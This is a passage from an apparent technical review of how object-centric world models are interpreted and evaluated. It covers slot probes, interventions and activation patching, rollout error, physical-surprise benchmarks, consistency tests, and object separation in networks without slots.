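The researchers tested the idea with a transformer that had no Slot Attention. They added one penalty for pixels that attend to several slots and another for using more numbers than the model needs. They scored the results on a scale where 100 means each pixel depends on a single slot. On simple flat shapes, the two penalties together raised the score from 57.0 to 95.0, compared with 91.4 for a standard Slot Attention model. On CLEVR6, the score rose from 54.8 to 83.8, while the Slot Attention model scored 95.3. But the Slot Attention model's decoder draws each slot separately and couldn't reproduce reflections, which accounts for part of its higher score.

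### One object per slot is still a code

Suppose the theorem holds and the red block's slot describes only the red block. The true slot is (*x*, *y*), the block's column and row, and the learned slot is (*x* + *y*², *y*).

| True position | Learned slot |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (5, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (6, 2) |
| (1, 3) | (10, 3) |

This function is invertible, so the slot contains everything about the red block's position. But someone who read the first number as the column would think the block had moved five columns to the right when it had moved up one cell. The function could also mix position with colour and size, and the theorem allows a different function for each slot. C-SWM's transition graphs were readable because its code happened to be close to linear, which the theorem does not require.

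*LinSlot* (2026) aims to separate the attributes within a slot. It assumes that a slot is a linear mixture of attributes whose values form bell-shaped clusters. Under these assumptions, it proves that the attributes can be recovered up to their order, scale and zero point. A person would then need only a few known values to calibrate each attribute. However, the proof depends on the mixture being linear, and the function in the table above isn't linear.

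### Masks and decoded slots

The quickest check is to look at a slot's mask. If the mask covers the red block in every frame, the slot is probably tracking that block. The mask doesn't show what the slot's numbers mean, and it helps little when the object is out of sight. Even in *iSEE* (2026), a method for following hidden objects, a slot could switch to a similar-looking object while its original object was hidden.

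A person can learn more by decoding one slot at a time. They pass the red block's slot through the decoder without the others and look at the picture. They can then change one number, decode again and see whether the block moves, grows or changes colour. For the slot in the table above, increasing the first number would move the block right, and increasing only the second would move it up and to the left. With enough of these pictures, a person could work out the code.

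*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes SlotAdapt, which removes an object from a photograph by deactivating its slot and adds one by transferring a slot from another image. These edits show that the decoder uses the slot to represent that object, but not that a transition model does, because SlotAdapt doesn't predict what happens next.

A decoder's output can also misrepresent what a slot contains. The decoder may ignore information in the slot, as in the image experiments by Brady and colleagues. A powerful decoder may also add plausible details that the slot doesn't contain, because it has learned what objects usually look like. C-SWM and most JEPAs have no decoder.

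### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a property from a latent state. Unlike a decoded picture, it gives a measurable error. To probe for position, a researcher freezes the model, collects images in which every block's position is known, and trains the probe to predict the positions from the slots. The researcher then tests the probe on images left out of training.

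Probing slots takes an extra step because nobody has labelled which slot belongs to which block. Suppose the probe predicts positions of 1.2 from slot 1 and 3.9 from slot 2, and the red block is actually at 4 and the blue block at 1. Matching slot 1 to red and slot 2 to blue gives a total squared error of 16.25, while the opposite matching gives 0.05. The researcher uses the matching with the smaller error. When there are many objects, the standard Hungarian algorithm finds this matching efficiently.

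Matching answers to blocks can make a probe look better than it is. A probe that answered 1.5 and 4 for every image would often be roughly right, because the matching pairs each answer with the nearer block. The fair baseline is therefore the best set of constant answers, scored with the same matching.

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in a large early study, *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They trained 250 models, including Slot Attention, three other object-centric methods and two kinds of scene-centric autoencoder, on five sets of computer-generated images. For each model, they trained probes on 10,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others. The probes predicted most object properties accurately from slots. Probes on the autoencoders were usually less accurate, but not always by much. Probes were also more accurate on models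 that separated the objects in an image better.

Dittadi and colleagues then gave one object in each test image a new colour, texture or shape. The probes still read the other objects about as well as before, which supports the idea that slots keep objects apart. But they often did much worse on the changed object. Training new probes on the altered images didn't help much, so the slots themselves probably represented that object less well. Cropping the images, covering part of them or adding more objects also made the probes less accurate, and retraining the probes recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

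These models are now old, and all the images were synthetic, but the study still illustrates a practical problem. Probes are least reliable for unusual objects, and people may most want to know how a model represents those objects.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that a code is simple. A linear probe could recover every block's position even from the running-total vector in the first section, and a larger probe can do more of the computation itself. It also helps to probe the red block's slot for the blue block's position. If the probe predicts that position better than the constant baseline does, and the two positions aren't correlated in the test images, the slot contains information about the blue block too.

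### A readable position that the model ignores

A probe is a separate network that researchers add after training. It can therefore find information that the world model never uses.

Suppose a red block moves right along a corridor of five cells, one cell per step, and stops at the wall after cell 5. Its slot contains two numbers, the position *p* and the number of steps *t* since the video began. The transition model has learned to add 1 to *p* whenever *t* is less than 4, and to add 1 to *t* at every step.

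If every training video starts with the block in cell 1, this model is always right. The block reaches cell 5 when *t* is 4, and the model predicts that it stops. A probe reads the position perfectly, since *p* is the position. But the model's prediction of whether the block moves depends only on *t*.

An intervention reveals this. At step 1, a person changes one number in the slot and lets the model continue without seeing new images.

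| Predicted position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *p* changed to 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| *t* changed to 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With *p* changed to 5, the block should stay against the wall, but the model moves it through. With *t* changed to 4, the model stops the block in the middle of an empty corridor. A probe would read the position correctly in every row. The model would also fail on an ordinary video that started in cell 3, so the error isn't just an artefact of a strange edit.

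A related problem occurs in real networks. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) tested a robot controller whose internal states contained a lot of information about the future, and found that the controller hardly used it. At the deepest of four layers tested, a probe that used all the features explained 89% of the variation in the future. A probe restricted to the eight directions that most affected the robot's actions explained only 41%, less than the 71% for eight random directions. The researchers then erased the information about the future that the robot's state and planned action didn't already account for. The robot's actions changed about as little as when the researchers erased a random part of the network's state.

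The converse also needs care. If a probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that the probe can't read.

### Changing a slot and running the model forward

Only interventions test whether the transition model uses what a person has read. When a simulator is available, a thorough test has five steps.

1. Run the model from its current slots without an edit and record the rollout.
2. Edit one slot and run the model again without giving it any new images.
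3. Make the same change in the simulator and record what really happens.
4. Compare the change in the model's rollout with the change in the simulator.
5. Repeat the test with a control, such as an edit to a different object or a random edit of the same size.

The simplest edit removes a slot. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) did this on Physion++, a set of videos for testing physical prediction. Hiding the relevant object's slot lowered accuracy from 71.75% to 63.25%, while hiding an irrelevant object's slot lowered it only to 70.88%. The comparison with an irrelevant object is needed because removing any slot gives the model an unusual input. The test shows that the prediction depends on the right object, but not whether the model used that object's position, speed or colour.

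A researcher can also replace the red block's slot with one from another scene in which the red block is somewhere else. This has an advantage over editing individual numbers, because the encoder produced the new slot from a real image and the researcher doesn't need to know how slots encode position. Exchanging two slots within the same scene usually proves nothing, because a graph network or transformer that treats slots as a set would give the same predictions in a different order.

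Editing one property of a slot is the most specific test and the easiest to get wrong, because the edit has to cover every frame the model reads. SlotFormer, for example, reads slots from six frames. If a person moves the blue block only in the latest frame, the other five still show it in its old place, and the model may treat the edit as a sudden jump.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves. Editing the encoded board at one layer had some effect, but editing it at several layers worked better. The paper concludes that one layer may be enough for reading a world model but not for controlling it.

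Running the model forward matters because an edit can affect the next output and then disappear. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) suppressed the direction in a model's hidden state that a probe had linked to a physical property. For example, if that direction is the first coordinate, suppressing it fully turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). For one of the models, the researchers decoded the edited state without rerunning the dynamics. This tests whether the decoded output depends on the direction, but not whether later predictions do. The researchers warn that a change in the output doesn't prove the model has a separate module for the property.

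*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) avoids this gap by patching a change of velocity into the model's hidden state and then letting the model continue on its own. The model predicts two circular objects and receives their positions and velocities as numbers, so it doesn't have to find objects in images. *Compact but Moving* (2026) uses a model of the same kind, with 192 numbers in its hidden state, and finds that a patch along four directions can represent a change to one object's velocity. The researchers compare the model's predictions after the patch with its predictions when it receives the edited velocity as an ordinary observation. If the model fails even with the ordinary observation, its dynamics are wrong, but if it fails only with the patch, the patch probably changed the wrong numbers. The four directions are specific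 to one trained model, so another training run would need its own.

### Editing the connection between two objects

Sood and Lee (2026), in *FORCE*, applied all five steps to a model that learns from video. They edited the relations between slots instead of the slots themselves. In their simulation, four objects move in a box and two hidden springs each connect a pair. Slot Attention finds the objects in frozen DINOv2 features, and the model takes each object's position from the centre of its slot's attention map. It then watches 16 frames and infers a vector for each pair, from which it calculates two numbers, α and β. The force that pulls the pair together is

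α × distance − β,

so the spring is at rest when the distance is β/α.

If α is 2, β is 1 and the objects are 0.7 apart, the rest distance is 0.5 and the force is 0.4. Setting both α and β to 0 removes the spring. Changing only β to 1.2 instead raises the rest distance to 0.6 and lowers the force to 0.2. A person can also give one spring the rest distance of another, or copy a spring to a pair of objects that had none.

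Sood and Lee score the change that an edit causes, not the final positions, because the model's ordinary prediction error is 1.5 to 11 times as large as the true effect of an edit. The score is the cosine of the angle between the model's change and the simulator's, averaged over the objects that should respond. It is 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they are opposed. An edit may do nothing if the model has found no spring between the chosen pair, which is scored as 0. The score doesn't depend on the size of the change, so a model that moved an object in the right direction but ten times too far would still score 1.

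| | New clips | Development clips | Guess without a model | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a spring | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Change its rest distance | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Transfer a rest distance | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Introduce a spring | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The "guess" column gives the scores, on the development clips, for simply pushing the pair in the direction that the edit would plausibly move it. The model clearly does better than guessing on three of the edits, but for changing the rest distance, guessing achieves most of the model's score. Making the edit on the wrong pair gave scores near zero, so the responses were specific to the chosen pair.

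The last column shows the same architecture trained and tested on exact positions. Its much higher scores suggest that the main problem is finding the objects precisely enough in video. Sood and Lee tested this by adding noise to the exact positions. Performance collapsed at about 1.7 pixels of noise, beyond which the model predicted worse than simply assuming that the objects move freely. The slots locate objects with an error of 3.8 pixels, which a person looking at a mask would hardly notice because each object is about 36 pixels across. The usual mask scores don't measure this error directly.

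Position errors reduce accuracy mainly by distorting velocity, which the model has to estimate from positions in successive frames. The estimated starting velocity was off by 65% of its true size. When the researchers supplied the correct pairs, the score for removing a spring rose from 0.20 to 0.25, and when they then supplied the true velocities, it rose to 0.38. The model was also much better at large effects than small ones. Removal scored 0.42 on the fifth of responses that should have been largest and −0.06 on the fifth that should have been smallest.

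A model can undo an edit by recomputing what was edited. FORCE normally infers each relation once and keeps it fixed. When Sood and Lee made it infer the relations again at every step, the effect of removing a spring fell by 80% after ten steps and disappeared after 21. Edits to a C-SWM edge vector would have the same problem, since the graph network recalculates the vector from the slots at each step.

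The experiment gave the model a lot of help by building in the simulator's own rule for updating positions and a force formula with the right form for a spring. A simple statistic based on the distance between two objects found the connected pairs at least as well as the learned relations did. The method assumes that relations last, so it doesn't cover collisions, which are the main interactions in the block examples. Slots can also change shortly before contact, which would make edits around a collision harder to interpret.

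### A common tool for these tests

Researchers usually write new code for each world model they want to probe or edit, which makes results hard to compare. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with WorldModelLens, an open-source tool released in June 2026. To connect a model, a researcher writes an adapter with four required functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, supply a starting state and draw a sample from the encoder's output. The adapter also declares which optional parts the model has, such as a decoder, a reward predictor or a policy, so an analysis that needs a decoder can skip models without one.

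WorldModelLens gives each internal value a name and a time step. A person can record the value, or overwrite it and let the model continue. They can also replay a recorded sequence with an edit and see how the predicted future changes. A test of this kind exposed the step counter in the corridor.

The tool measures the effect of an edit by activation patching. Suppose one image shows the blue block next to the red one, and the model predicts that red stays in column 1. In another image blue is far away, and the model predicts that red moves to column 2. The researcher runs the model on the second image but overwrites blue's slot with the recorded slot from the first. If the model now predicts column 1.25, the patch has recovered

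(1.25 − 2) / (1 − 2) = 75%

of the difference. The tool limits this figure to between 0 and 100%, so a patch that pushes the prediction the wrong way looks the same as one that does nothing.

The paper lists adapters for nine models, including PlaNet, IRIS, TD-MPC2, three versions of Dreamer, and the original model by Ha and Schmidhuber. None of them uses slots. A slot model should fit the four functions, but its adapter would have to track which slot belongs to which object. Otherwise, a patch could put the blue block's values into another block's slot.

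So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the tool in depth only on I-JEPA, which predicts the encoding of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. They compared the patches the model attended to most with those that contributed most to its prediction, as measured by a gradient-based method. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and in three of the four layers the agreement was indistinguishable from zero. This is another reason not to treat attention weights as explanations. But I-JEPA takes no actions and has no policy, so the demonstration doesn't show that replaying edits can explain an agent's predictions or choices.

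The tool is at an early stage, and some adapters use reimplemented models instead of the original trained ones. In preliminary measurements on I-JEPA, attaching the tool without recording anything slowed each step by about 12%, and recording every internal value made each step take nearly seven times as long. A researcher could therefore leave it attached while an agent runs, but would have to choose in advance which few values to record.

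## Testing whether the world model predicts correctly

A world model can be interpretable and still make wrong predictions. For example, a probe may recover the red block's position from its slot, and an intervention may confirm that the transition model uses this information, but the model may still predict the wrong cell for the block's next position. Researchers check for such errors by comparing the model's predictions with what really happens, and the result depends heavily on how they measure the difference.

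### Pixel error and latent ranking

The most obvious method is to decode the predicted state into an image and compare it with the true image pixel by pixel. C-SWM has no decoder, so Kipf and colleagues trained one after training the model. They also gave the autoencoder a new decoder of the same design to make the comparison fair.

On 2D shapes, the pixel errors of the two models differed by several orders of magnitude, but both models scored almost perfectly on the first step when evaluated by ranking their latent states. The decoded pictures fit the ranking better than the pixel errors. The autoencoder made clear mistakes that built up over time, but it often still had several blocks in the right place after many steps.

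Pixel error is a poor guide here, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each pixel has a brightness of 1 if it shows a block and 0 if it shows the background. The five blocks cover 500 of the 2,500 pixels.

| Predicted picture | Total squared pixel error | Red's distance from its true cell |
|---|---|---|
| Red one cell away | 200 | 1 |
| Red four cells away | 200 | 4 |
| All blocks correct, background too bright by 0.3 | 180 | 0 |

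If the model predicts a block in the wrong place, 100 pixels are wrong where the block should be and another 100 are wrong where the model put it, however far apart the two places are. Predicting a slightly too bright background adds almost as much error, even if every block is in the right place.

### When leaving out an object improves the score

Latent ranking has a different weakness, because it can only test what the encoder has kept. Kipf and colleagues want the latent state to discard any information that isn't needed to predict the next latent state. But the transition model never has to predict an object that the encoder leaves out, so an encoder can meet this aim, and may even score better, by dropping an object that is hard to predict.

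In a simplified game of Pong, the paddle moves exactly as the player directs, but the ball bounces off it at random. The ball is equally likely to end up at height 9 or height 1, so a model that minimises its squared error predicts 5. In the table, the ball ends up at 9. One model encodes the paddle and the ball, and the other encodes only the paddle.

| | Paddle | Ball | Distance from true state, both encoded | Distance, paddle only |
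|---|---|---|---|---|
| True next state | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 6.1 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference state A | 4 | 8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Reference state B | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 3 |
| Reference state C | 1 | 5 | 6.4 | 5 |

For the model that encodes both objects, the prediction has rank 2 because reference state A is closer to the truth. The model that encodes only the paddle gets rank 1, the best possible score, even though it can't predict whether the paddle will meet the ball.

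Better reference states would expose the omission. Suppose the test also includes a state with the paddle at 6 and the ball at 2. The paddle-only model maps this state and the true one to the same latent state, so its prediction falls to rank 2, while the other model's rank doesn't change. A ranking test should therefore include reference states that differ from the true state in only one object.

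Pixel error might not reveal the missing ball either, because small objects hardly affect it. Training a probe for the ball's position is safer, as is scoring each object separately if the true positions are known. In the real Pong experiments, the C-SWM with the best ranking had only one slot, and the ranking alone doesn't show whether that slot tracked the ball.

### How errors grow over a rollout

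Each step of a rollout adds a new error and also changes the errors already there. If every prediction adds an error of ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by L, the error after *n* steps is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose the one-step error ε is 0.01 grid cells. The error after ten steps then depends on L. If L is 0.5, as it might be for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the error is 0.02 cells. If L is 1, the error is 0.10 cells. If L is 1.5, as it might be when balls bounce off one another and small differences in angle matter, the error is 1.13 cells.

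A world model can predict one step accurately and still predict poorly over several steps. In Kipf and colleagues' three-body simulation, C-SWM and a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its latent states during training, both had a Hits at 1 of 100 after one step. After ten steps, the variational autoencoder scored 23.6, less than a third of C-SWM's score.

Multiplying the one-step score by itself also doesn't reliably predict accuracy over many steps. If each step succeeded independently, the autoencoder's one-step score of 98.7% on 2D shapes would imply about 88% after ten steps, but it scored 6.5%. One reason is that a near miss can count as a hit but still give the next prediction a wrong starting point. Another is that the transition model learned from encoded images, and after a few steps its input may be unlike any of them. Researchers should therefore test a model over at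 least as many steps as the agent will plan ahead.

### Surprise at impossible events

Researchers can also test whether a model detects impossible events. These violation-of-expectation tests come from developmental psychology, where researchers measure how long infants look at possible and impossible events. With a world model, they usually measure prediction error instead. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that if a model's predictions capture real physics, its prediction error should be lower for possible videos than for impossible ones.

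*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a current benchmark of 1,416 computer-generated videos. It tests whether a model recognizes that objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move continuously and don't pass through one another. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick. Each movement appears in both a possible and an impossible video, so preferring one kind of movement doesn't help a model.

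The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 50.

| | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Cosmos | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | not given |

Gemini, a language model that can process video, answered questions about whether each video was plausible. For the other three models, Bordes and colleagues measured prediction error. The main-set scores are slightly inflated because, for most models, they come from the best of about a dozen settings. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, V-JEPA's drop from 98.3 to 53.8 shows that near-perfect results on simple scenes may not carry over to realistic ones. Bordes and colleagues think memory is part of the problem, since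 objects in the new videos stay hidden for longer.

A good score on a surprise test can also be misleading. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a sphere that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the encoding of the rest.

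| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

In both settings, the error was higher on average when the sphere stopped. The error depended on how the sphere moved, regardless of whether the movement was possible. If the researchers had tested only the opening, they might have concluded that the model had learned that objects need support.

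An alarm based on this error would work badly. Hristov and colleagues used separate scenes to choose an error threshold, then classified every video above it as impossible. This method was right 53.9% of the time overall, 80.7% for openings and 27.1% for solid platforms. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the sphere landed normally on a platform.

Appearance also affects the error. In Physion++ videos of physical interactions, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered a smaller V-JEPA 2 model's error, while repeating a single frame raised it. On PushT, DINO-WM's error rose by 0.003 on average when the model received the wrong action, but by 0.050 when the researchers changed an object's colour, even though they had matched the two changes for how much they altered the picture.

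A model with poor surprise scores may still contain physical information. In a newer result on IntPhys 2, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's latent states distinguished possible from impossible videos 57.9% of the time, modestly better than chance. This measures what a probe can extract from the latent states, not whether the model's own predictions are right.

### Different routes to the same state

An implicit world model has no separate transition model that a person can run, so researchers have to test it through the network's outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) check whether those outputs are consistent. If two sequences of actions lead to the same state, the same continuations should be possible after both. In the block world, for example, moving the red block right and then up leads to the same state as moving it up and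 then right, provided nothing is in the way. If two sequences lead to different states, at least one continuation should be possible after only one of them.

Checking only whether the next step is legal can miss serious problems. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

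Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. One transformer learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

| | Shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 99% |
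| Same continuations after two routes to the same state | 10% | 50% |
| True differences between two states that the model detects | 20% | 100% |
| Differences in the model's output that are real | 35% | 99% |

(The first row is rounded, as neither model was perfect.)

The probe suggests that both models represent the taxi's location. Yet the shortest-path model usually allows different continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so its predictions don't consistently depend on that location. The same-state test is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the model makes a single false distinction between them.

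A test with detours shows that these inconsistencies matter in practice. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half of its turns replaced. It was trained on many more kinds of route and had also scored better on the consistency tests.

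### What a model learns from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a network with their inductive-bias probe. They train the network further on new tasks and examine what kind of rule it tends to learn from limited data.

1. The researchers create a small set of examples in which the correct answer depends only on the true state. For a taxi, the answer might be "yes" at some intersections and "no" at others.
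2. They train the network on these examples and record its answers to new inputs.
3. They repeat this with many different sets of examples. If the network generalises by state, inputs that share a state should consistently get the same answer, and inputs in different states should often get different answers.

In the best-known experiment, a transformer learned to predict planetary orbits from 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further on 100 small tasks based on the planets' state (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities). After this training, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

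They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model trained on the true state gave the correct law every time.

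The test may be a little unfair about mass, because a light planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a heavy sun, and a model can predict the orbit well without representing it. But the distance can be calculated directly from the positions in the input, and three of the five formulas left it out.

The results for Othello were also poor. The transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer in the same state and 0.62 for telling different states apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no previous training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues found that trained networks tended to group together boards that had the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move, but not to answer other questions about the board.

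Further training changes the network, so this probe doesn't show which rule the original network used to make predictions. A model could predict orbits well enough for an agent that only needs orbit predictions. The probe measures whether what the model has learned will help with other tasks.

### Changing the task after free exploration

A good world model should be useful for tasks that the learner didn't know about while exploring. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called WorldTest. The learner first explores an environment without reward. It can restart the environment any number of times and decides when to stop. The researchers then change the environment and set a goal. The learner knows in advance what type of task to expect, but not the details.

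AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks in each (129 in total). In the first task, the learner fills in hidden parts of the final image in a sequence. In the second, it reports when the environment first stops following its original rules. In the block world, this might be when blue first moves through red. In the third, it plans a series of actions that reaches a given arrangement.

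Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five frontier AI models, and people did substantially better. They attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explore and how they revise their beliefs. AI models have improved quickly since the benchmark appeared, so the gap may now be smaller.

AutumnBench scores only behaviour, so it can compare people, language models and agents with slots without interpreting their internal states. But this also makes a failure hard to explain, because the learner may have explored badly, learned the wrong dynamics or planned poorly with a correct model.

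### Which tests have included object-centric models

Researchers have used some of these tests on object-centric models, but the newer ones come mostly from work on other kinds of network.

| Test | Models tested in the work described here |
|---|---|
| Pixel error and latent ranking over rollouts | C-SWM and scene-centric models |
| Surprise at impossible events | Early models based on object masks, and recent video models without slots |
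| Same-state and different-state tests | Sequence models and large language models |
| Inductive-bias probe | Sequence models |
| Changed tasks after free exploration | People and five frontier AI models |

The early surprise tests offer some support for working with objects. In *IntPhys* (2018), models that predicted object masks did better than models that predicted pixels. However, mask-based models don't have to learn slots, and the success of some depends on object information that researchers built in. None of the systems in the IntPhys 2 results uses slots.

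The same-state test would be easy to adapt to C-SWM. One could run two rollouts, one that moves the red object right and then up and one that moves it up and then right, and check whether they end in the same latent state. The test has to use rollouts because C-SWM encodes each image separately. Two real sequences that end in the same image therefore always end in the same latent state, even if the transition model is wrong.

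Slots could also make surprise tests more informative, because researchers could measure the prediction error for each object separately. If a ball rolled through a brick, the ball's slot should have a high error and the slot for a distant chair should not. But a slot that switches to another object would also produce a high error, even in an ordinary video. Researchers would have to check that each slot had stayed on its object before treating a high error as a sign of impossible physics.

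## Object representations in networks without slots

Slots are designed to keep each object's features separate, but a network without slots might learn to do this from data. Several recent experiments suggest that such networks often do, though less cleanly. If so, the argument for slots in an interpretable agent depends less on whether a model represents objects than on how easily a person can find and change those representations.

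### Testing which object changed

Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, trained matching models with and without slots on five sets of videos. They mainly compared C-SWM with a scene-centric counterpart called CWM (contrastive world model). CWM encodes each image as one vector, with 50 numbers for the simpler videos and 500 for the harder ones, and predicts the next vector with an ordinary network instead of a graph network. On the two MOVi sets, where one frame isn't enough to predict the next, both models use a transformer.

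CWM predicted about as well as C-SWM, and sometimes better, on all five sets. The researchers then tested whether CWM's single vector represented the objects separately.

1. They took two images that were identical except that one object had changed.
2. They encoded both images and calculated how much each number in the latent state had changed, ignoring the sign.
3. They trained a linear classifier to name the changed object from these differences.
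4. They measured its accuracy on new pairs of images.

| Videos | What they show | Accuracy for CWM |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | The 3D blocks from the C-SWM experiments | Near 100% |
| 3-body physics | Three bodies that attract one another | Near 100% |
| Multi-dSprites | Four flat shapes that move, turn and change size at random | About 70% |
| MOVi (simple) | Five simulated cubes that interact physically | About 70% |
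| MOVi-A | Objects whose number, shape, mass and friction vary | About 70% |

These results used the most training data, and accuracy was lower with less. Guessing among five cubes would be right 20% of the time, and untrained networks did only slightly better. So CWM learned to separate the objects during training, although nothing in its architecture required it to.

Predicting the next state was crucial. Saanum and colleagues trained another contrastive model, without predicting the next frame, to match each frame with a randomly altered version of itself and distinguish it from altered versions of other frames. Its accuracy on the test was close to chance. Autoencoders also tended to separate objects better when they had to predict the next frame. A plausible reason is that a model can recognise a scene from any code that differs between scenes, but prediction is easier if the code changes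 in a regular way when one object moves.

The quality of a model's images was a poor indicator of how well it separated objects. On the MOVi videos, the autoencoder that only reconstructed the current frame produced better images than the one that predicted the next frame, but it was much worse at separating the objects.

Other scene-centric models also contain accessible information about objects. In LeWM, a linear probe recovers the agent's position in the TwoRoom task with a correlation of about 0.996, and *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction, found about the same value. But the position of only one thing matters in this task, so it barely tests whether the model represents objects separately. Maes and colleagues also probed LeWM on a task with a robot arm and a cube, and the cube's orientation was hard to recover from any of the three models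 they compared.

### Why the C-SWM ablation came out differently

These results seem to contradict the original C-SWM experiments, in which removing the slots lowered the ten-step score on 2D shapes from 99.9 to 24.1. Different videos don't fully explain the conflict, because Kipf and colleagues also removed the slots on 3D blocks, the same world as Saanum's cubes, and the model scored only 48.7 after five steps.

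The loss is one possible explanation. C-SWM's original loss pushes a negative sample away from the true next state, so the transition model plays no part in that term. Saanum and colleagues push the negative sample away from the predicted next state instead:

L = ‖*z*′ − *ẑ*‖² + max(0, λ − ‖*z̃* − *ẑ*‖²),

where *ẑ* is the prediction, *z*′ is the true next latent state, *z̃* is the negative sample and λ is a margin. Both terms now train the transition model. However, Saanum and colleagues used this loss for the models with slots too, so it can explain the conflict only if it helps a model without slots more.

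CWM also uses more numbers to represent the cubes: 50, compared with ten in total across C-SWM's five slots. C-SWM's transition model predicts a change and adds it to the current state, whereas CWM predicts the next state directly. The amount of training data may matter too. Kipf and colleagues trained C-SWM on 100,000 transitions, and CWM's predictions improved as its training set grew.

The original results also varied widely between runs. Without slots, C-SWM's one-step score on 2D shapes had a standard error of 18.1 points over four runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 36 points. Removing the slots may therefore have made training unreliable rather than making good predictions impossible.

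The actions probably don't explain the conflict. Each action in the cubes world selects one block, which gives even a model without slots a hint about what the objects are. But the three-body videos have no actions, and CWM separated those objects almost perfectly.

A direct test would start from the C-SWM ablation and vary the loss, the size of the latent state and the amount of data one at a time. Until someone runs that test, the safest conclusion is that good prediction in these simple worlds doesn't require slots, though slots may make it easier to learn.

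The results on the harder videos don't show whether slots help there, because C-SWM is a weak representative of slot models. Its extractor can't separate objects that look the same, and Saanum and colleagues kept its original settings. They suggest comparing larger slot models, such as VideoSAUR, with scene-centric models on natural videos.

### Separable and disjoint codes

A score of 100% on the test doesn't mean that each object has its own part of the latent state. Suppose the red and blue blocks are on a line at positions *r* and *b*, and a network encodes them in two neurons:

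*n*₁ = 3*r* + *b*, *n*₂ = *r* + 3*b*.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red at 1, blue at 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Red moves to 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Blue moves to 3 instead | 6 | 10 |

Moving the red block by one cell changes the two neurons by 3 and 1, and moving the blue block by one cell changes them by 1 and 3. A classifier can therefore always identify the moved block by checking which neuron changed more. The code is separable but not disjoint, because both neurons depend on both blocks. In a disjoint code, such as *n*₁ = 3*r* and *n*₂ = 3*b*, each neuron would depend on only one block.

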